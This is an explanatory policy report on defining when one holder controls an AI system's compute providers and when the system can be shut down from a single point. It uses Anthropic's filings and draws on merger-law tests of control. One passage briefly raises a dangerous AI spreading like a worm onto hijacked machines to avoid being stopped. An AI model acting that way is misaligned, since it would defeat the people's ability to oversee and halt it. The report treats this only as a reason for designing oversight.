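# Defining when one entity controls an AI system's compute providers, and when it can be shut down from a single point

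## What the two definitions are for

An AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT runs on a very large number of specialised computers, and its developer often rents many of them from other companies. As a result, one party might gain control of so many of these suppliers that it can dictate terms to the developer and, through the developer, to everyone who uses the system. The same party, or a different one, might also be able to shut the system down without anyone else's cooperation.

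Any government, treaty organisation, company board, trust or pair of contracting companies that wants a rule about either power has to define exactly when somebody has it. Here, *the body* means whichever of them sets and applies the definitions. The body has to decide when one holder, meaning a person, company, state or group acting together, has acquired the system's suppliers of computing capacity, and who could terminate the system by acting alone. These questions are harder than they look because the answers depend on what counts as a supplier, how much control is enough, and whether a system that has stopped only for a day, or only in one country, counts as terminated.

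### How an AI system depends on compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses "compute" to mean the computing power and infrastructure that AI models need for training and use. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights are stored in a file that the owner can copy and keep anywhere. To run the model, an operator loads a copy of the weights onto chips, which compute a reply to each user's request, a process called inference. Losing a set of machines therefore stops only the copies running on them. A developer that still has the file can load it onto other chips if it can find enough of them.

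Training and inference both need AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once, and it is difficult to find enough of them. A single data centre, a building with the power supply and cooling to run these chips, may hold tens of thousands. Training is more demanding than inference because the chips must stay closely synchronised. Tom's Hardware explains that this is why the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which mixes chip generations, was poorly suited to its owner's training but suited Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which wanted it for inference. Elsewhere, the same chips are used for both. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) described a million Amazon chips across three US states, most of them answering users' requests. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused the training by day,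 when demand rose.

Egan and Heim report that the compute used in training grew 55 million-fold between 2010 and 2023, and that having their own data centre had become impractical for most developers. These developers turned to cloud services, which rent out computing capacity over a network. A company that supplies such capacity is a compute provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to the legal entity that owns and operates the data centres, not to the buildings. It also counts companies that supply compute to themselves. Otherwise a developer could escape a rule by calling its use internal. The definition excludes companies that only sell access to a finished model.

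One AI system can have several compute providers, as Anthropic's Claude does. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, and up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports a further commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, the owner of Colossus 1. These are spending commitments over several years, so they are weak evidence of how much of Claude each provider runs today.

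A long list of suppliers also gives less protection than it seems to. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, finds that OpenAI's ties to Microsoft rest largely on contract (Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and has access to its technology until 2032), while Anthropic's ties to its providers are more a matter of engineering. Both kinds of tie make it hard to leave. Engineers tune a family of models to a particular kind of chip, and moving the work to another kind takes a great deal of effort and may reduce performance. The suppliers also have competing interests. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and direct rivals, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such relationships could harm its access to compute.

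### Continuity and stoppability

A body might want these definitions for either of two purposes. One is *continuity*, meaning that no single party should be able to seize or switch off a system many people depend on. The other is *stoppability*, meaning that somebody should always be able to stop a system that has become dangerous. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict.

The case for continuity starts from the number of people who depend on AI services. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports a poll of 500 US executives suggesting that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow. This is weak evidence, because it rests on executives' guesses and Zapier, which ran the poll, sells automation software. But even a tenth of that share would be a great many firms, and they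 would tend to be disrupted at the same time because most companies rely on the same few developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three developers accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The AI Now Institute (2023), a research group, had already warned that concentrated compute creates single points of failure.

The threat of cutting off a system's compute may do more harm than an outage. Whoever holds that power can raise the price, favour one customer over another, or make the developer change what the system will and won't do, all without carrying out the threat. Users might never learn of it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) acknowledges that concentrated power can support innovation and spread advanced capabilities widely, but finds it most troubling where the people affected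 cannot understand a decision, negotiate, change providers or obtain a review. A rival product somewhere in the market does not solve these problems.

The argument for stoppability is that an AI system may go wrong in a way its developer cannot or will not correct. Heim and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves like a computer worm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to be able to shut such a system down fast. This is fairly simple if the system runs in data centres, but much harder if copies have spread to personal computers or to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). Compute providers are the obvious place to put the shutdown power. Egan and Heim observe that a cloud provider can restrict or cut off a customer at any stage, whereas an exporter cannot call back a chip. Heim and colleagues therefore want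 providers to enforce rules as well as keep records, with the power to disable a system that breaks the rules. On this view, it is useful to have only a few large providers at known addresses, because that makes shutdown easier.

In May 2026, after SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that harm humanity. Musk runs SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the formal press release did not contain this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. By the standard of continuity, the arrangement is a fault, because the head of a rival developer claims the power to take away machines on which Claude's users rely. By the standard of stoppability, it is a safeguard, because someone outside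 Anthropic says he is able and willing to cut off the compute. The safeguard is weaker than it looks, since Anthropic has other providers. IBTimes UK reports that the contracts do allow either side to cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, which is too slow for an emergency but still enough to worry a customer.

Suppose six providers host a system, and it ends only if all six cut it off. If each obeys an emergency order in time with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the stop succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so it fails in roughly one emergency in four. If any one of the six can end the system alone, an emergency stop almost never fails. But if each provider has a 5% chance in a given year of cutting the system off wrongly, through error, coercion or a grudge, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about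 one in four. These numbers are invented, and real providers do not fail independently, but the tradeoff between the two arrangements does not depend on the exact numbers.

Giving the shutdown switch to a public authority under law, and keeping it from commercial rivals, may partly reconcile the two aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at the same time. A system that has escaped onto hijacked machines serves neither aim. A body could also combine the two definitions, for example by requiring that any two of three named authorities can stop the system together and that no company can do so alone. Still, the switch works for whoever gets hold of it, including a government that has stopped obeying its own law. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that states and companies can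 use compute to put pressure on others because it is easy to meter and easy to deny, and a few firms control its production. These properties are also the reason for wanting shared control of it.

A body therefore has to state whether it wants continuity or stoppability before it sets a threshold, because a figure such as forty per cent could be either a maximum or a minimum. If it wants continuity, it will cap the share of a system's compute that one holder may control. It will also treat any single point of termination (a party, facility, account or legal power that suffices alone to end the system) as a defect to remove. A body that wants stoppability will instead set a minimum for how much of the compute the stopping authority can reach, and will treat the lack of a single point of termination as a defect.

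### Triggers and the two ways they fail

A trigger is the stated condition that brings a rule's consequences into effect, such as one holder controlling the providers of more than 40% of a system's compute. A missed trigger is a case where the holder has the power the body was worried about, but the rule doesn't take effect. A false trigger is a case where the rule takes effect even though the holder lacks that power.

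Merger law provides an example of a miss. As an analysis in Tech Policy Press explains, merger review depends on whether a deal gives one company enough power over another's strategic decisions to count as control. If it does not, the deal generally goes ahead, however much influence the buyer gains without reaching control, and much of the influence in frontier AI is of this kind. A rule that counted any stake as control would produce a false trigger for a pension fund with a small non-voting stake in each of five cloud companies.

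How readily a trigger should fire depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *M* be the harm from a miss, *F* the harm from a false trigger, and *p* the probability, on the evidence, that the holder really has the power. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting has an expected harm of *pM*, so the body should act when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false trigger, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. Nobody can estimate *M* and *F* reliably, but the formula shows why a trigger that only requires a holder to file a notice can be far more sensitive than one that forces a sale.

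The aim also determines which mistake is worse when judging whether a particular company could shut down the system alone. If a body wants continuity, overlooking such a company leaves users exposed to a shutdown, while wrongly identifying one wastes some money on spare capacity. If a body wants to be able to stop the system, wrongly identifying one is the dangerous mistake, because the authority learns only during an emergency that the company can't shut the system down alone.

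The remaining choice is between a fixed numerical rule and a standard that somebody applies case by case. Anyone can check a number in advance, and it leaves little to argue about, but a holder who wants to avoid a 40% rule will stop at 39%. A standard such as "decisive power over the system's operation" would cover that holder but leave everyone else unsure whether it applies to them. The outcome then depends heavily on who applies the standard. Musk's standard, "harm humanity", has no definition, and the blogger Willison reasonably inferred that Musk would decide what it covers.

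A definition can combine a fixed threshold with judgement. Egan and Heim propose a numerical threshold for their scheme, in which providers would identify and report the largest users of compute. They would set it in total computing operations, because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill, and they want the government to reassess it periodically so that it covers only high-risk developers. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which came out of a purchase of cloud services for EU institutions, also uses both. Bidders answer 43 questions, and each answer corresponds to a level from 0 to 4. The lowest level in any of eight areas becomes the overall result, but an evaluator decides whether a claimed level is justified. In its list of lessons, the Commission reports that the top level, which allows no critical dependence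 on suppliers outside the EU, is of little use while everyone depends on foreign chips. It suggests relaxing that level so that the scale can distinguish providers by, among other things, their exposure to hostile takeover.

### Who might adopt the definitions

A definition has effect only as far as the body applying it can enforce it. A competition authority can investigate a merger and in many countries block it, but it assesses effects on markets, and what happens to a single AI system may not noticeably affect a market. A regulator with powers over compute providers, of the kind Heim and colleagues propose, could demand records of how much compute each customer uses and order a provider to cut a customer off. Its orders would be enforceable only where its law applies, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential.

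A treaty organisation could reach further, if states created one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a certain amount of compute. It would rely on controls over how chips are made, distributed and used, including tracking and a global registry. The scheme intervenes before powerful systems exist, so shutting down one that is already running would require further measures.

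A developer can adopt these definitions as limits on itself. Its board chooses which compute contracts to sign and can refuse to depend too heavily on one provider, but it cannot stop that provider's shareholders from selling their shares. A trust that wrote the definitions into its rules would need to make sure it could act on them, because it may have less power than its name suggests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, but a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and thezvi concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

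The parties to a contract have the narrowest reach because they can bind only each other, but they can act quickly and without anyone else's permission. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that compute contracts often forbid a customer to transfer the contract without the provider's written consent. It is harder to determine whether buying the customer's shares counts as a transfer, since the contract stays in the same company's name. A developer could in turn bargain for the right to end the contract if its provider's ownership changes.

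### Whether any instrument already joins the two

No law or treaty in force appears to test the whole set of providers behind one AI system for both control by one entity and shutdown from a single point. The closest is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of assurance. At level 2, a provider controlled by a non-EU state or company would have to show that it has prevented its controller from disrupting or degrading the service. At level 3, the provider would have to be free of such control, unless the Commission has recognised the country concerned. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, one condition of recognition is that the country cannot compel providers to degrade or disrupt service.

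This does link control of a provider to the power to switch something off. But the test assesses each provider separately, so it can't add up several partial holdings into power over one system. It also covers only foreign control, so a European holder could buy every provider on the list without failing it. And the drafters have already put continuity of service first, because they treat a foreign controller's power to disrupt a service purely as a threat in the assurance levels. A body that wants both definitions for one AI system has to borrow tests of control from merger law, methods for adding up holdings from ownership rules, and methods for finding single points of termination from reliability engineering.

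## Listing the compute providers and measuring their shares

A body needs a list of a system's compute providers and the share each one supplies before it can find that one holder controls 40% of the compute. Both are hard to get for a system as large as Claude. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts for computing power, some with former cryptocurrency miners and data centre startups. A single machine may also involve several companies, with one owning the chip, another owning the building and a third keeping the machine running.

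### Which company counts as the provider

Under Heim and colleagues' definition, the compute provider is the company that owns and operates the data centre. This works for SpaceX, which owns both Colossus 1 and the Nvidia chips inside it, but works poorly when different companies own the building and the chips. Anthropic plans to get a growing share of its compute through such arrangements. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme named Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) names Fluidstack as one of the companies that develop and run such sites, and notes that some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators.

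The chips may have yet another owner. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom in a $63 billion deal and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom makes these chips, known as TPUs, to Google's design. One rack can therefore involve a designer, a manufacturer, an owner, the owner's lenders, a landlord, a site operator and a power supplier.

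A workable rule is to assign each block of compute to the company that operates the machines and could withdraw them from the AI system without anyone else's help. If two companies could do so, the block goes to the one that can cut off this system without cutting off others. For example, it would go to a cloud company that can close one customer's account rather than to a power supplier that would have to cut power to the whole site. Each block then has exactly one provider, so the shares add up to 100%.

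The rule counts the operator as the provider, which is usually right when the concern is a sudden loss of service but hides concentration further up the chain. The table shows what a body would miss if it counted providers at only one layer.

| Layer | Example behind Claude | What a count at this layer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX | Two operators may depend on the same chip owner, landlord or power plant |
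| Chip owner | SpaceX; the new company in the $63 billion deal | An owner who has leased out its chips may be unable to touch them unless the customer defaults |
| Landlord | The owners of Anthropic Direct buildings | A landlord may have no access to the machines or to the customer's account |
| Power supplier | On-site gas generation | Backup power, and any operator who can act sooner |
| Chip designer | Google for TPUs, Nvidia for GPUs | A designer cannot call back chips it has already sold |
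| Lender | The banks behind the $63 billion deal | Everything that happens while the borrower keeps paying |

The body should therefore record the other layers in separate columns and decide which of them matter. When it tests a holder, it should count every block the holder reaches through any of those layers, but count each block only once. Suppose a holder operates 25% of the compute and owns the chips in 30% of it, and 10% of the compute is in both groups. The holder reaches 45% in total. Neither column shows that figure, and adding the columns would give 55% because the overlap would be counted twice.

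A provider's share can change several times over depending on whether it is measured by cloud contracts or by chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists nine compute deals from the company's share prospectus, worth a total of $782–807 billion. Google's own cloud contract makes up about 14% of that sum. But Google's TPU chips account for 51–53% of it, because Anthropic also leases them from Broadcom and expects Google and others to deliver more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. A body worried about an immediate cut-off would use the 14%, while one worried that Google might stop improving the chips or their software would use the higher figure.

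Broadcom also shows why a ranking should not mix layers. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Broadcom tops the list of Anthropic's commitments with about $161 billion, ahead of Google, SpaceX and Amazon. That money rents only equipment, while money paid to a cloud company also covers the building, power and staff. A dollar therefore buys more chips from Broadcom than from a cloud company, so the ranking understates Broadcom's share of the chips.

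Sales channels don't belong on the list of compute providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the three cloud companies' marketplaces. That figure reflects who bills the customer, so it shouldn't be read as a share of compute.

When there are dozens of contracts, the body also needs a rule for when to stop listing providers. It could list them from largest to smallest until they cover 95% of the compute, then check whether the remaining 5% could change the result. Suppose a holder has 37% of all the compute through the listed providers. It might also control some or all of the unlisted 5%, so its true share is between 37% and 42%. The body could stop there if the limit were 50%, but would have to keep looking if it were 40%.

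### Shares of committed spending

Spending is the natural place to start, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose large contracts. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 (registration number 333-299633). It amended the filing several times before its shares began trading on 19 November, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November.

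In the October version, Anthropic promised at least $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033. These minimums add up to $269.4 billion, and the shares are 42.5% for Google, 40.8% for Amazon and 16.7% for Microsoft.

These percentages depend on the length of the contracts as much as on the amount of compute. Google's contract runs for 88 months, Amazon's for 120 and Microsoft's for 79. Spread evenly over those terms, the contracts come to about $15.6 billion, $11.0 billion and $6.8 billion a year. Google's and Amazon's shares of the three, which were nearly equal by total contract value, become 46.7% and 32.9% by annual value.

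Including SpaceX changes the shares much more. In June it disclosed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which nearly equals Google's yearly average. By October the two companies had enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two disclosures and found a new rate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. At that rate, SpaceX would receive more per year than the three cloud companies' yearly averages combined.

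| Measure | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum commitments, three cloud companies | 42.5% | 40.8% | 16.7% | – |
| The same, plus SpaceX's $120.5 billion ceiling | 29.4% | 28.2% | 11.5% | 30.9% |
| Yearly average, SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month | 32.2% | 22.7% | 14.1% | 31.0% |
| Yearly average, SpaceX at $3.1 billion a month | 22.1% | 15.6% | 9.7% | 52.7% |
| Minimums plus SpaceX's non-cancellable months | 39.8% | 38.2% | 15.6% | 6.5% |

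The last row reflects the notice terms in the SpaceX contracts. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so the second could end around the end of May 2027 at the earliest. If either side gave notice on the first possible day, Anthropic would still owe at most $18.6 billion, which is six months at the full rate from December 2026. A stricter body might leave SpaceX out entirely, which would give the same result as the first row.

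SpaceX's share thus ranges from zero to 53% on the same facts. Leaving out cancellable contracts makes sense for estimating how much compute Anthropic can count on in 2029, but it makes little sense for assessing continuity. SpaceX can cancel as well as Anthropic, and a supplier that can leave on short notice is a greater danger to Claude's users than one committed for seven years.

Yearly averages are also flawed, because payments start low and grow as machines arrive. Tom's Hardware spread Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts, including Broadcom's leases, over their terms (using SpaceX's full monthly rate) and got about $103 billion a year. Yet Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of all Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. A body with access to the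 contracts should use the payments scheduled for a particular year, while outsiders can use the average as a substitute.

The figures need a date, whichever measure is used. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, the minimums were $111.1 billion, $110 billion and $31.4 billion, which put Google at 44.0% of the three. The October figures put it at 42.5%. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compared the October filing with the 10 November filing and found that Google's minimum had risen to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's to at least $47.2 billion, which puts Google at 43.6%. A rule with a 43% limit would have applied to Google in September, stopped applying in October and applied again in November, even if no machines had moved.

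### Why the published totals disagree

Calculating a share also requires a total, and between late September and mid-November journalists published at least seven for Anthropic, ranging from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. Listing the deals behind each total explains most of the differences.

The lowest figure comes from Reuters, which reported that Anthropic's long-term commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026, for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. Forlini describes the same sum as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. She adds the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity delivered from 2028 to 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion. Reuters' date is more plausible, because Global Data Center Hub found $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025 and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, far below $417 billion.

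*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by CNA about the September draft, gives amounts for six partners. Three are the minimums above. The others are $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases, up to $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The six amounts total $518.2 billion.

The $750 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a later draft. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) divides it into more than $600 billion already signed and up to $150 billion under negotiation. The signed part is consistent with the $518 billion plus the $86 billion that Anthropic had promised to the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. The $150 billion appears to be for the later TPU capacity.

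The public prospectus then raised SpaceX's ceiling by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's minimum by $3.4 billion. Adding these increases to the earlier total gives about $807 billion. This is the top of Tom's Hardware's range and the source of the "roughly $800 billion" in thezvi's commentary. MarketWatch published the same figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly cautions against reading the total as a fixed debt, because it mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates.

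Anthropic left its own total blank in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company entered $895.4 billion on 2 November, and the amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), the total excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without a fixed price, which include the later TPU capacity and AMD's chips. Removing those two from Tom's Hardware's list reduces its total from $800 billion to about $640 billion. Some $250 billion of Anthropic's total must therefore come from contracts that aren't on the list, probably for buildings and power, since some of those run for 20 years.

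Percentages based on the named deals cover only a little over 70% of what Anthropic has promised to spend. For a body calculating shares, this gap matters more than the choice between $750 billion and $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, which leaves nearly as much for the fifteen years after. Because the total includes so much future spending, it can't be used to infer who is running Claude today.

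### Contracted and working capacity

The bill for compute that Anthropic has already received is much smaller. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts it at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion under short-term contracts. In the same quarter, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Neither company's filing connects this revenue to the $5.0 billion. If they are the same money, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's compute that quarter, measured by cost.

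SpaceX's share would be lower if measured in machines, because short-term compute, according to Anthropic, costs significantly more than long-term compute. Suppose it costs twice as much per unit. The $5.0 billion then buys what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract, and SpaceX's share falls from about half to about a third. The real price difference is unknown. Spending is an unreliable measure in general because a provider that raises its prices appears to supply more compute.

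Measuring shares in megawatts avoids the problem of price. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expects more than 3,500 megawatts this year and wants to double that next year. According to IBTimes UK, Colossus 1 offers more than 300 megawatts, which would be about 9% of this year's total. SpaceX's share must be higher, since later agreements added to the original deal.

Ranking the providers by the power capacity they have promised gives yet another order. InterCapital's investor research piece *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and Broadcom together. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports up to 1 gigawatt from Microsoft. By these figures, Amazon would supply about half the total, although it came second on minimum commitments. But the figures are maximums announced at different times,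 and some of the capacity won't exist for years.

A body that measures compute in megawatts has to say where it measures the power. If a site draws 100 megawatts from the grid and uses 20 for cooling and other overheads, only 80 reach the computers. Counting grid power at one provider and chip power at another will overstate the first provider's share relative to the second's. Even power measured at the chips is an imperfect guide to compute, because newer chips usually do more work per watt.

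### Counting chips and counting work

The body could count the chips themselves, which seems more direct, but it would have to piece together who owns them from announcements. No public register records ownership, and a global registry is only a proposal. SpaceX has over 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, and Amazon was running about a million of its own chips for Anthropic in 2025. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that Google was to supply up to a million TPUs. Anthropic itself owns little. Global Data Center Hub found that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

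Adding up these counts would treat every chip as equal, so the body can pick a reference chip and give each type a weight *w*, the work one chip of that type does in an hour divided by the work the reference chip does. A provider with *n* chips of one type contributes *n* × *w* units, and its share is its units divided by the total for all providers. If one provider has 100,000 chips of weight 1 and the only other provider has 50,000 of weight 3, the first has two thirds of the chips but only 40% of the compute (100,000 of 250,000 units).

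The weight given to each type of chip is open to dispute. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, which real workloads seldom reach, and a chip may be good at serving users but poor at training. Running the AI system's own model on each type of chip and measuring the output gives better weights. However, the results apply only to that system, and any change to the model or its software requires a new test.

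The most direct measure is the share of work each provider's machines do, for instance the share of all users' requests they answered over the past three months. Anthropic should be able to produce this figure. Forlini describes the software Anthropic built to decide which workloads run on which chips at which cloud company, and such a program can also record the work it assigns. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, since developers and providers treat such numbers as confidential.

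A developer could also manipulate a provider's measured share by moving requests away from it shortly before the measuring date. Averaging over a quarter makes this harder, and also recording the share on the highest day makes it easier to detect. Even an accurate record doesn't show idle capacity. A provider that answers 10% of requests today may have enough spare machines to answer 30% tomorrow.

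### Training and serving

A single share for all compute can mislead badly, because serving users takes up the smaller part of it. Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on free access, so serving was at most about a third of the total. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

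Suppose a provider has 20% of all the compute and uses it only to serve users. If serving takes a third of the total, this provider handles 60% of it. The provider would not exceed a 40% limit on overall compute, although its departure would interrupt most users' work. A provider's share of training can also be larger than its share of overall compute. Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner" in October 2025, so Amazon's overall share may understate how much the next version of Claude depends on it.

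Anthropic doesn't publish how training and serving are split across its providers, and describes its compute as one resource shared by all workloads. The split can also change within a day, as it did on the Amazon chips that trained models in the evening and answered requests during the day. A body should ask for separate figures for training and serving, each averaged over several weeks, and should count machines that do both by the hours they spend on each.

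### Which measure suits which aim

For continuity, the best measure is each operator's share of recent serving work, recorded alongside the other operators' spare capacity. The share indicates how much work would stop if that operator withdrew, and the spare capacity indicates how much could resume elsewhere. Cancellable contracts count in full, but contracts for machines that don't exist yet are excluded because withdrawing them can't interrupt a service.

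Future capacity does count towards a holder's power to pressure the developer. A developer that has planned its next model around machines due in 2027 can lose a great deal if the supplier delays them. Contracted capacity for each of the next two or three years, in megawatts or weighted chips, measures this power better than a lifetime total in dollars. Some of that capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depends on conditions such as the supplier's financing or can be terminated, and nearly all of it falls due after September 2027. Lambda has already failed to meet one condition, securing the lease on a facility in time, so either side may now cancel $34.9 billion of its contract. TNOnline reports that neither has given notice.

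To measure stoppability, the body should count every working machine that could run the system, including idle machines and those now used for training, because someone trying to keep a dangerous system running could load its weights onto any of them. Serving accounts for only about a third of this total, so a stopping authority that can reach the operators of 90% of today's serving work may reach a much smaller share of the total. Weighted chips are the right unit for this count, and megawatts are a tolerable substitute.

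A body that has only public documents cannot properly apply any of these measures. For the autumn of 2026, it could defend putting SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute at 9%, based on the power of Colossus 1, or at about 50%, based on third-quarter spending. This uncertainty is enough to justify asking Anthropic for its workload records, but the estimates would be a poor basis for forcing anyone to sell.

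## Deciding when someone controls a provider

Once a body knows how much of an AI system's compute a provider supplies, it needs to know who can tell that provider what to do. Lawmakers have written many tests of control for other purposes, such as reviewing mergers, screening foreign investors and enforcing sanctions. A body can borrow their wording, along with decades of answers to hard cases. But the tests often give different results for the same shareholder, so the choice of test can determine who counts as controlling the provider.

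### Half the votes or half the board

The simplest test comes from the US premerger rules, which make companies notify the authorities before large acquisitions. Under *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions*, a holder controls a corporation if it has at least 50% of the voting securities or a contractual power to name at least 50% of the directors. For partnerships and other unincorporated businesses, the holder needs a right to at least half the profits, or to at least half the assets if the business dissolves. Two equal owners therefore both control the company.

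The rules use this test to work out which companies belong to one group. Whether a purchase needs a filing depends largely on its value, so the buyer of a small but expensive stake may have to file without controlling the company.

A body can usually apply the test from a share register and a company's founding documents. This takes little work, but it also makes it easy for investors to arrange their rights so that they don't meet the test. In September 2024 a lawyer asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps administer the rules, about an investor who would name one of a company's three directors, where that director would cast a majority of the board's votes. In the FTC's *Request for Informal HSR Guidance* (2024), staff agreed that the investor was not the company's parent, and so did not count as controlling it, though they warned against arrangements designed to evade the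 law.

The rules also have a gap for state-controlled companies. They do not treat a foreign state as an "entity", so two companies under the same state's control do not belong to one group, even if both supply cloud computing to the same AI system. A body that borrows the wording should remove this exception.

The 50% figure has been stable. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2018) clarified how the test applies to trusts. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down an expanded filing form, and Mondaq reports that the agencies went back to the old one. That dispute was over how much paperwork companies must submit and did not involve the test for control.

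### Decisive influence and the power to block

In its guidance on jurisdiction under EU merger law, the European Commission (2008) defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company, whether through shares, contracts or other means. The law sets no fixed percentage of shares. The holder must actually be able to exercise this influence, but need not have done so. The influence must cover strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan, major investments and the choice of senior managers.

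A shareholder can have decisive influence over a provider without being able to pass a proposal alone. Suppose a provider needs 75% of its votes to approve a budget, and only one shareholder has more than 25%. That shareholder can't impose a budget but can block any budget. The Commission calls this negative sole control. If two or more shareholders can each block strategic decisions, they have joint control, because the provider can't make those decisions unless they agree.

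Investors commonly ask for the right to block a change in the company's statutes, an increase in its capital or its liquidation. The Commission treats these vetoes as ordinary protection for the investors' money, not as control. This exclusion suits a body that wants continuity, because a shareholder who can only stop a provider from winding itself up doesn't threaten the AI system's users and may even help them.

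The EU rules also require control to last, which does not suit this purpose. The Commission generally disregards a start-up period of joint control if it lasts no more than a year and a binding agreement then gives one shareholder sole control. That makes sense for a regulator concerned with market structure, but somebody who controls a provider for one week can switch off its machines during that week. A body should drop this requirement but keep the rule on "parked" shares, under which the later buyer is still taken into account when a bank temporarily holds a company for it.

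The drawback of the EU test is that whoever applies it has to read shareholder agreements, company statutes and records of past meetings, many of which are confidential. A competition authority can demand these documents, but a developer's board would have to obtain them by contract.

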